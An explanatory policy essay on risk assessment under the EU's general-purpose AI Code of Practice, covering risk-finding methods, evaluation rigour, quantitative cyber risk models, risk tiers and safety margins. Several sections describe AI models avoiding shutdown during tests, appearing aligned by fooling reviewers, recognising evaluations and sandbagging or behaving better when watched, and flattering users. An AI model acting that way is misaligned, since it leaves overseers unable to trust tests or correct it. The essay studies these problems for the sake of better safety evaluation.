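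The company can test the strength of its safeguards at step 1 and the model's ability to carry out steps 2 and 3. Step 4 depends on how fast other people repair their software, so the company needs outside data. The right comparison is with what the same five people could do using an older model. If they could already do all this, the new model adds little risk.

One scenario is not enough. A hostile state would have more skill and different targets, and an autonomous model might attack a network without being told to. The Code sets no minimum number of scenarios, so the company again has to justify its choice.

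### Finding risks that no checklist contains

A checklist contains only risks that someone has already thought of, but engineers in older industries have developed many techniques for finding other risks. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, found more than 100 techniques in a leading international standard and in the practice of finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten that seemed suitable for catastrophic risks from AI, based on argument rather than trials inside AI companies. They expected many of the techniques to be obvious to risk managers in other industries.

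In the fishbone method, one of the ten, a team starts with an unwanted event and repeatedly asks how it might occur. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a model that avoids being shut down during a test. The team would look for causes in the model's abilities, in the researchers, whom the model might persuade, and in the test procedure, which might leave the model unwatched during shift changes. The method is quick and cheap, but it handles feedback loops badly, so it would be a poor way to study competition between AI companies.

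*Failure mode and effects analysis* examines how each component of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to the training that is supposed to align a model with human intentions. The failure is that the model only appears aligned, the cause is that training rewarded answers that fooled human reviewers, and the effect is harmful action that nobody requested. An extended version of the method also ranks failures, and it rates this one as catastrophic, of low but non-zero probability, and extremely unlikely to be detected. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) widens the analysis to tools, staff and governance, to include problems such as a changed software interface or an unclear rule about whom to alert. For agents, it adds failures in planning and action.

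Koessler and Schuett did not include this technique among their ten. They left out many methods designed for unreliable hardware because they expected AI catastrophes to arise from complex interactions rather than from a broken part. They thought such methods might be worth reconsidering if companies began using one AI system to restrain another. Many companies now do this, since the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are often AI models themselves.

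*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, is meant for accidents that arise from interactions. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who controls what and with what feedback. In the hospital scenario, the provider's monitoring team controls access to the model by suspending accounts and gets feedback from usage logs. The analyst considers four ways this control could be unsafe. The team might fail to suspend the criminals, suspend a hospital's own security staff while they are using the model to repair the flaw, act too late, or lift the suspension too soon.

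*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. Suppose the filter correctly passes each of the criminals' requests, because each is harmless by itself, and the monitoring team reviews suspicious accounts within 24 hours, as its rules require. If the criminals need only six hours, the attack succeeds even though the filter and the team both worked as intended. An analysis that examines each component separately could easily miss this.

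The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint on the system. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. A company that gives its model new tools on Monday but doesn't adapt its monitoring until Friday violates this constraint for four days.

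*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to the development and operation of AI systems and found that it could detect potential sources of harm in both. The method takes a lot of labour, so teams may be tempted to give the work to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found hazards such as unlogged model calls and reports released while validation errors remain unresolved. These results are encouraging, but finding some hazards is a fairly easy test. Giving one team a checklist and another team STPA, then comparing what each missed, would be more informative. Koessler and Schuett "strongly recommend" risk taxonomies, which are much like well-organised checklists, but only "encourage" companies to use STPA.

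Horizon scanning means watching systematically for early signs of change. It matters here because evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge while capabilities advance rapidly, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Koessler and Schuett describe one way to organise the search, which is to combine two important trends into four possible futures. For the hospital scenario, the trends might be how soon freely downloadable models match the best ones and how quickly hospitals install software fixes. The future in which attackers soon have such models and hospitals are slow to install fixes deserves attention even if it isn't the most likely. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that such scenarios come true, so a company should use them to prepare rather than to predict. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose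 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, add that developers should keep track of important risks even when nobody can measure them yet.

In open-ended testing, experts explore the model without a fixed list of dangers. Campos and colleagues illustrate its value with models that can read very long texts. Such a model can become dangerous by reading biology papers during a conversation, as well as by learning from them in training, which was developers' earlier concern. Removing the papers from the training data is therefore no longer enough. Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to do open-ended testing, and they want a fuller risk analysis whenever it reveals something new and severe.

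The Code requires open-ended testing only as part of the model evaluations for each risk the company has already identified. A company could arguably comply without testing for any other risk. In practice, a good tester will notice surprises anyway, and the company must consider relevant information about the model when it next lists candidate risks. Still, an explicit duty to search for unknown risks would be better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company only 10% on this point. The company praised its network of expert internal testers but did not commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk.

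### The dispute over fundamental rights

The two-part list caused a long argument during the drafting. The third draft, of March 2025, listed risks that every signatory had to assess. It also had a second list, which Tech Policy Press reported had gone from "additional" to "optional". Discrimination and privacy were on the optional list. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that assessing the risks of sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images had also become voluntary.

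The drafters replied that other laws dealt better with these risks. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), published by the digital-rights organisation CDT, reviewed those laws and found gaps in each. Most of the AI Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that sells access to a model but runs no such service does not have to carry one out.

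The legal argument concerned the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argued that once a model is classified as presenting systemic risk, its provider must deal with any systemic risk to health, safety or rights, without further narrowing. The chairs disagreed, and in their statement on the final Code they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition.

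The chairs' argument is stronger, because the condition is in the definition of systemic risk as well as in the rules for classifying models. But it has uncomfortable results. Hacker and colleagues discuss software that produces fake nude images of real people. The harm is severe and widespread, but it probably isn't a systemic risk under the Act, because image models far from the frontier can cause it. Other harms to rights may well qualify. CDT cites research in which larger language models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. If that pattern holds for current models, this kind of discrimination grows with capability, as the risk of cyberattacks does.

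The final Code dropped the word "optional". Every signatory must now compile candidate risks from five types, including risks to fundamental rights, and the definition of harmful manipulation also mentions these rights. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that had criticised the third draft, welcomed the final text's "clearer, more comprehensive approach" to systemic risk. But according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the final text contained weaker provisions on risk assessment. Hacker and colleagues think the indirect route leaves it uncertain whether providers will really consider discrimination or the mass production of false information.

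The critics are right that a company can examine discrimination, decide that it fails one of the three conditions and stop there, but can't do this with loss of control. Yet loss of control might also fail the conditions if a company had to prove that it spreads along the value chain, especially when the model never leaves the company's own computers. The drafters specified the four risks partly because they judged them too dangerous to leave to each company's reading of the definition. The Commission could make a similar case for large-scale discrimination when it reviews the Code.

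### Do the lists fit AI agents?

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. The text of Appendix 1.3 covers them rather well. It lists autonomous operation, long-term planning, tool use, collusion with other AI systems and failures to coordinate with them. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that these sources of risk closely match the problems that agents pose.

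They see a greater difficulty in who must identify the risks. A model's provider cannot foresee every risk that appears only when another company connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. In their opening example, Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Such uneven performance is hard to classify among systemic risks. Newer models make fewer mistakes at any given task, which suggests that the risk falls as capabilities rise, but people also trust newer models with more important tasks.

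Risks that arise between agents fit least well. Suppose banks use trading agents from six different providers, and all six react to the same news by selling. Each agent's decision might be sensible by itself, but the market could still crash. Hacker and colleagues count such interactions among the systemic risks that the AI Act overlooks. The Code mentions interactions with other AI systems as a source of risk, but Measure 2.1 requires each provider to identify risks "stemming from the model", meaning its own model. All six providers could therefore follow this measure conscientiously and still not identify the risk of a crash.

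The AI Office is better placed to notice such patterns, because it receives reports from all the signatories. It could also act on what it finds, since signatories must take account of relevant risk information it sends them. But someone at the Office would need time to look for the patterns. In July 2025 the chairs warned that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they recommended a foresight unit to do it.

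## Analysing the risks and estimating their size

Once a company has its risk scenarios, it must do four things for every risk on its list under Measures 3.1 to 3.4 of the Code: gather information that does not depend on the model, test the model, describe how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe that harm would be.

In the hospital scenario, tests of the model can't show how many criminal groups would use it for such attacks, or how much harm two weeks of cancelled operations would cause. Incident databases and interviews with hospital managers help answer those questions but contain no information about the new model. The company combines both kinds of evidence in a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to estimate the risk. It may repeat this process. For example, if the estimate depends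 mainly on how quickly hospitals repair their software, the company can look for better data on that.

The Code's methods for gathering outside information include the literature reviews, forecasts and interviews that already helped to identify the risks, as well as analyses of what other models on the market can do. These analyses show how much help criminals could already get elsewhere.

Companies can test a model with methods ranging from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what the company wants to know, but they are expensive and sometimes impossible, because the company can't recruit some of the relevant actors, such as hostile intelligence services, as test subjects.

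### What makes a test rigorous

Appendix 3 requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its results are accurate for the test setting. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 tasks in a hacking benchmark. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 65%, so another model's score of 60% would not show that it is better. The Code suggests using larger samples, repeating runs, closely reading what the model did, and keeping the test questions out of the training data.

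Test results have external validity when they are a good guide to what happens outside the test. This is difficult to achieve partly because a model's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same scaffold raised one model's results on one measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. A company therefore can't use a standard correction to convert a result from one setup into an estimate for another.

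Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A company can support this by giving the AI Office its test code, or by having outsiders repeat the test. But a badly designed test can still be reproducible, because it can give the same wrong result each time.

The company must also bring out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation. At a minimum, its testers have to match the skill of the likely misusers in the scenario and give the model the tools it will have in normal use. Suppose the model writes a working attack program in 2% of attempts. A company that tries once will probably conclude that the model can't do it. Criminals who try 100 times have an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent, and they can easily check which program works. The testers should also have access to the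 version with the fewest safeguards, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability.

Even skilled testers may miss a model's worst behaviour, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively in April 2025, a problem the company's evaluations reportedly missed. Tests may also overstate risk. A cyberattack benchmark has no security staff watching the network, so a good score may exaggerate what the model could do against a real hospital.

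The European Commission's text gives the example of 20 business days for designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. That seems adequate for a test the team has used before, but tight for a new one. Members of the testing team can qualify through, for example, a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Where the Code requires outside evaluators, they must also get adequate time and access.

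### Models that recognise tests

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, which poses a harder problem for external validity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers assembled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. Their main measure is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families they compared, from Anthropic, OpenAI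 and Google, the newest model scored highest.

The exact figures depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model, instead of the best ones for each, lowered scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst model. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. But there are signs that models recognise tests without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, that model's internal activity showed it considering that it might be in a test. Counting only the cases where a model mentions the test in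 writing would therefore probably miss many.

A model that recognises it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging) or cheat by exploiting the fact that the task is artificial. In a test of propensities, it may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that this is most likely if the model infers that it must appear safe to be released. It may also behave worse, because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences.

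It is much less clear how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement on whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary that quotes Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging but thought that subtle cases could easily go undetected. The commentary sensibly proposes comparing a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on related harmless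 ones, because a model that does very well at ordinary biology but very badly at the dangerous kind may be hiding what it can do.

A high score on a dangerous task is therefore stronger evidence than a low one, provided the model didn't cheat. Reassuring results on propensities deserve the most doubt, because a model trying to pass would also behave well.

The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during tests and, where appropriate, access for testers to a model's internal activity. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that tests for loss of control now need such access. Another approach is to make tests more realistic and measure the improvement. The UK's AI Security Institute used records of its staff's real work with Claude Code, a programming agent, for comparison in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation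 Case-Study* (2026). Li and colleagues want companies to report how recognisable each test is alongside its results. The AI Office could reasonably ask for this already, as evidence of external validity.

### What public benchmarks cover

Companies could save much of this effort if well-known public benchmarks measured the right things. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do by sorting 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by 13 capabilities and 9 propensities based on the Code (the final Code has 14 and 10). The largest benchmark was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 115,700 questions.

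Researchers first labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. Prandi and colleagues then tried three language models on the sample and chose the one that agreed best with the human labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the whole collection. Its agreement beyond chance was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A question can count towards several categories.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
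|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion, deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
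| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

Even the large coverage figures overstate how much these risks are tested. Most of the hallucination questions are ordinary exam questions from MMLU, where a wrong answer may show only that the model doesn't know something. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories under the Code's four specified risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88.2% coverage, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. But more than nine-tenths of the manipulation figure comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and getting a fact wrong is not manipulation.

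The study shows convincingly that a company can't meet the Code with general benchmarks alone, but not that companies fail to test for dangerous abilities. The six benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, reasoning and bias, and include no specialised cyber or biology test. The researchers' own survey of company documents lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but they left it out of the analysis. Repeating the exercise on the tests that companies cite in their Model Reports would be more useful.

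### From test results to expected harm

Suppose the company has good test results. It still needs to connect them with harm, and Measure 3.3 requires it to build a risk model from its scenarios for this purpose. For cyberattacks, a simple one is:

expected yearly harm = criminal groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per incident

In an invented example, 200 groups each make 2 attempts a year to break into hospitals and similar targets. Without the new model, 1% of the 400 attempts succeed, which gives 4 incidents a year. With it, 1.5% succeed, which gives 6. If an incident costs EUR 50 million on average, the model adds EUR 100 million a year to expected harm, raising it from EUR 200 million to EUR 300 million.

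The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of several steps. For example, a group might have a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw, then a 25% chance of writing a program that exploits it, then a 20% chance of getting through before the defenders react. Its overall chance of success is then 1%. If the model raises only the middle figure, from 25% to 37.5%, the overall chance rises to 1.5%. The company can use test results to estimate this increase, because it can test how much the model helps with writing such programs.

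The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. If the success rate with the model were 1.2%, there would be 4.8 incidents and the model would add EUR 40 million of harm a year. At 3%, there would be 12 incidents and EUR 400 million of added harm. A company that can only place the rate between 1.2% and 3% would still have a tenfold range of estimates for the added harm, even if it knew every other input exactly.

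The average damage also does not show how much of the total comes from rare disasters. If 99 incidents in 100 cost EUR 10 million each and the hundredth costs EUR 4.01 billion, the average is still EUR 50 million, but the hundredth accounts for about 80% of the total cost. A regulator would probably want to know the chance of such a disaster as well as the average.

The example also leaves out defenders. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises firms to weigh the help their models give to defenders. If hospital security staff used the model to find and repair flaws, and this lowered the success rate from 1.5% to 1.25%, the added harm would halve to EUR 50 million. Counting this benefit is reasonable, but a company should first have evidence that hospitals will use the model this way.

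### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The weakest figure in the example is the rise from 1% to 1.5%. No benchmark measures it, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the question of how far capability tests can inform decisions about risk. Researchers have therefore begun to ask experts what a given test result would mean for real attacks. SaferAI tried this first in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turned the approach into a general method, which is to start with a scenario, estimate the risk without AI, and then estimate how much AI at different levels of ability would add.

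Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) present the fullest application so far in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine cyber risk models, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state, using the same four factors as the example above. They measured AI ability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

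For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, nine of the 43 human experts approached agreed to answer this question. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again. A complete set covers ten factors at five levels of difficulty, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round, and the process can take weeks or months.

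For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, each an instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different professional background in its instructions. One human expert looked for implausible answers. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

With the best AI of October 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and these are probably the better guide to today's models. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios, so a company that looked only at the chance of success, as the worked example does, could miss much of it.

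The two apparent decreases, in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms, are a reason to be cautious about the method. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI, and this alone lowered some averages. At least part of the decrease in espionage therefore results from how the simulated experts gave their estimates rather than from a change in the risk.

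On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also had lapses. One apparently overlooked the starting figure and gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

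*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) also proposes panels of simulated experts, because they are cheap enough to consult again whenever the evidence changes. That would suit the Code's repeated assessments. However, agreement with human experts gives only limited reassurance about the simulated ones, since nobody knows whether the humans are right.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers can use the AI's full capabilities without safeguards, and they do not model how defenders would respond. Both choices raise the estimates, while the caution of the simulated experts probably lowers them. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

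A later study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (July 2026), took a similar approach to worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. Experts estimated the chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more that year. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI that could help build such worms was widely available. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help, but such an increase is a good reason for companies to test whether their models can help build worms.

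### Numbers or words?

Measure 3.4 does not require a company to produce such figures. It may express its estimate as a number, as a range, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". It must use state-of-the-art methods, but these can also be qualitative.

The best argument for numbers is that they make disagreements visible. If one analyst in the hospital example puts the success rate at 1.5% and another at 3%, they can see where they differ and look for evidence. Two analysts who both write "moderate" may never notice that one means EUR 40 million and the other EUR 400 million. Numbers also let analysts compare AI risks with each other and with better-known dangers. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can turn out wrong, which helps people improve the next one. For example, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, some part of the model needs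 correcting.

This feedback works better for large effects than for small ones. In the example, the model raises the average from 4 incidents a year to 6. If incidents are independent, about one year in five would have 6 or more even without the model, so one such year would be only weak evidence that the model had raised the average.

The main argument against numerical estimates is that they often have no past frequency to start from. Nuclear engineers face a similar problem with rare accidents, but they can draw on records of how often pumps and valves fail. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a study by Matthew van der Merwe of catastrophic attacks on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far. Asking more experts does not supply the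 missing data. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, presents its probabilities as summaries of expert belief and warns that they are not calibrated frequencies.

Breaking a risk into small steps may not help either. In a discussion under SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic asked about effects that a chain of separate estimates could miss, such as a surge in attacks once they become very profitable, or better defences once the losses become serious. In the hospital example, a higher success rate might attract another 100 groups, which would bring the total to 9 incidents a year and the added harm to EUR 250 million.

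A precise figure can also look more reliable than it is. Jack Jones, who created a widely used method for quantifying cyber risk, told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, according to *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*. For example, an estimate of exactly EUR 103.7 million is almost certainly wrong, but a range of EUR 40 million to EUR 400 million may well be accurate.

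This is a good reason to avoid single figures, but a weak reason to use words instead. A company that writes "moderate" knows no more about the true success rate, and its readers can't tell how uncertain it is. A reasonable compromise is a scale of broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or so, which Murray and colleagues describe from other researchers' work. For cyberattacks, where there are some records of past incidents, companies should be able to give a range and name the input that matters most. For loss of control, a range for the final harm would be little more than a guess, but estimates for the separate steps, with the reasons behind them, would still give the AI Office more information than a single word.

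## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The company in the hospital example now expects its model to add EUR 100 million a year to the harm from cyberattacks, and must decide whether that is too much. Neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a limit, but Measure 4.1 requires the company to set its own criteria in its Framework, apply them to every systemic risk on its list, and justify why a model that meets them is acceptably safe.

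### Risk tiers

For each of the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers that the company defines in terms of the model's capabilities. The company may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures, but a ceiling in euros is not enough by itself.

For cyber offence, the company might collect 200 known flaws in remote-access software and count how many the model can exploit without human help. A model that exploits fewer than 20% of them would be in tier 1, 20% to 50% in tier 2, and more than 50% in tier 3. If the company's model exploits 35%, it is in tier 2. The Framework must also outline the safeguards each tier requires. At tier 2 the company might monitor accounts for signs of hacking, and at tier 3 it might give access only to security firms it has vetted.

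A company must always define at least one tier that its model has not reached. Otherwise, once the model passed the last tier, the company would have no further point at which it had promised to do more. If the next model exploits 60% of the flaws, the company has to define a fourth tier.

For other systemic risks, such as large-scale discrimination, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For instance, it could cap the difference between the model's error rates for different groups of people.

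Defining tiers is easier than justifying them. The company might argue that a tier 2 model with account monitoring adds less than EUR 60 million a year to expected harm, and that this is acceptable because it is small compared with the EUR 200 million of harm that would happen anyway. The AI Office can check the EUR 60 million figure against the company's risk model, but whether the added harm is acceptable is a value judgement that no test of the AI model can confirm.

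The company must also decide whether the overall risk is acceptable. If the four specified risks came to EUR 50 million each, all would be below a ceiling of EUR 60 million, but their total would be EUR 200 million. The Code has no rule for combining them. Adding them up is a reasonable start when the company has figures for all four, but it will probably have only a description in words for loss of control.

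### The safety margin

The company must leave a safety margin between its estimate and its limit. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to allow for three things that could make the risk larger than it looks:

- The sources of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out the model's full abilities, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
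- The safeguards may work less well than expected, because someone gets around them or switches them off, or because the model itself undermines them.

Suppose the company sets a ceiling of EUR 60 million a year on added harm and doubles its estimate as a safety margin. Its estimate of EUR 100 million then counts as EUR 200 million, so the model may not proceed as it is. If hospitals used the model to repair their software, the added harm would halve to EUR 50 million, but that would count as EUR 100 million and still exceed the ceiling. To pass, the company has to bring its estimate down to EUR 30 million. With 400 attacks a year and EUR 50 million of damage per successful attack, criminals who use the model may then succeed in at most 1.15% of their attempts, compared with 1.5% now and 1% without the model.

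The company could build the factor of two from separate allowances, such as 25% for later improvements in the model, 25% for errors in the assessment and 28% for failing safeguards (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.28 = 2). The Code prescribes neither a number nor a method. In this example, a factor of two is probably too small. The company's own range for the added harm went up to EUR 400 million, so doubling the central estimate covers only part of the uncertainty. It would be better to compare the upper end of the range with the ceiling. If the company's past assessments underestimated harm by a factor of three, it should use a factor of at least three.

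A margin can also apply to test results. A model that exploits 46% of the 200 flaws is in tier 2, but if the flaws are a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 53%. Because the top of that range falls in tier 3, a cautious company would apply the tier 3 safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly treats any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI plans either to find a way of testing that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper bound.

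### What follows from a negative decision

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first take appropriate measures. As necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall one already released. It must then add safeguards and repeat the full assessment.

The same duty applies if the company can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. For example, a model that adds EUR 25 million counts as EUR 50 million with the margin, which is acceptable. But if the company expects new tools to raise the EUR 25 million to EUR 35 million in two months, the model will then count as EUR 70 million, so the company has to act now.

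In EU product law, withdrawal generally means stopping further supply, and recall means getting back what customers already have. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do both by switching off access, which makes mistakes easier to correct. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of OpenAI's 2025 thresholds, cites this as a reason to regard misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes. People would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company could then take the model offline. But a company can't effectively recall a model's parameters once it has published them for download, so it should require a much larger safety margin before publishing them.

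### Company thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capabilities. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before using it internally on a large scale.

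A model is at the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working programs to exploit them. A model is also at this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

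In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model crosses the cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company must then protect the model against theft. Before general release, an internal body must also approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards are adequate.

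Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the AI Act's definition of risk because both concern the probability and severity of harm. But to apply it, the company needs a risk model like the one in the hospital example, and two analysts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. OpenAI can apply its thresholds just by testing the AI model, but they don't show how much harm to expect.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic assessed its models' cyber abilities but set no formal threshold for cyberattacks at which particular safeguards became compulsory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, provides for Risk Reports with rules on publication and external review, a roadmap for safety work, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) said one aim of the February rewrite, which introduced version 3.0, was to make its decisions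 more transparent and accountable. Reports help outsiders judge the company's reasoning, but outsiders can hold the company to less if it hasn't set a limit beforehand.

These public documents may differ from what the companies give the AI Office. The Code requires Anthropic, as a signatory, to have measurable tiers for cyber offence whether or not its general policy contains them. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly leaves out persuasion and sets no thresholds for nuclear and radiological threats. The Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, so OpenAI has to define the missing ones elsewhere.

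### The first model at the Critical level

The forum critique called OpenAI's High cyber threshold vague and said that Critical sounded "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI applied a safety margin in practice by acting before it was sure.

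Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so the company had to judge whether a few successful attacks were enough to meet it. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but a company under more pressure could have read "many" differently.

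OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release two days later. The company had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. This may well have been the right decision, but it is hard to check against the company's own rule. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer one for the company's largest planned run, but other work continued under stricter controls, so this was not a complete halt. OpenAI set out what the safeguards had to achieve but gave no pass mark. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, but OpenAI did not publish the minimum acceptable refusal rate.

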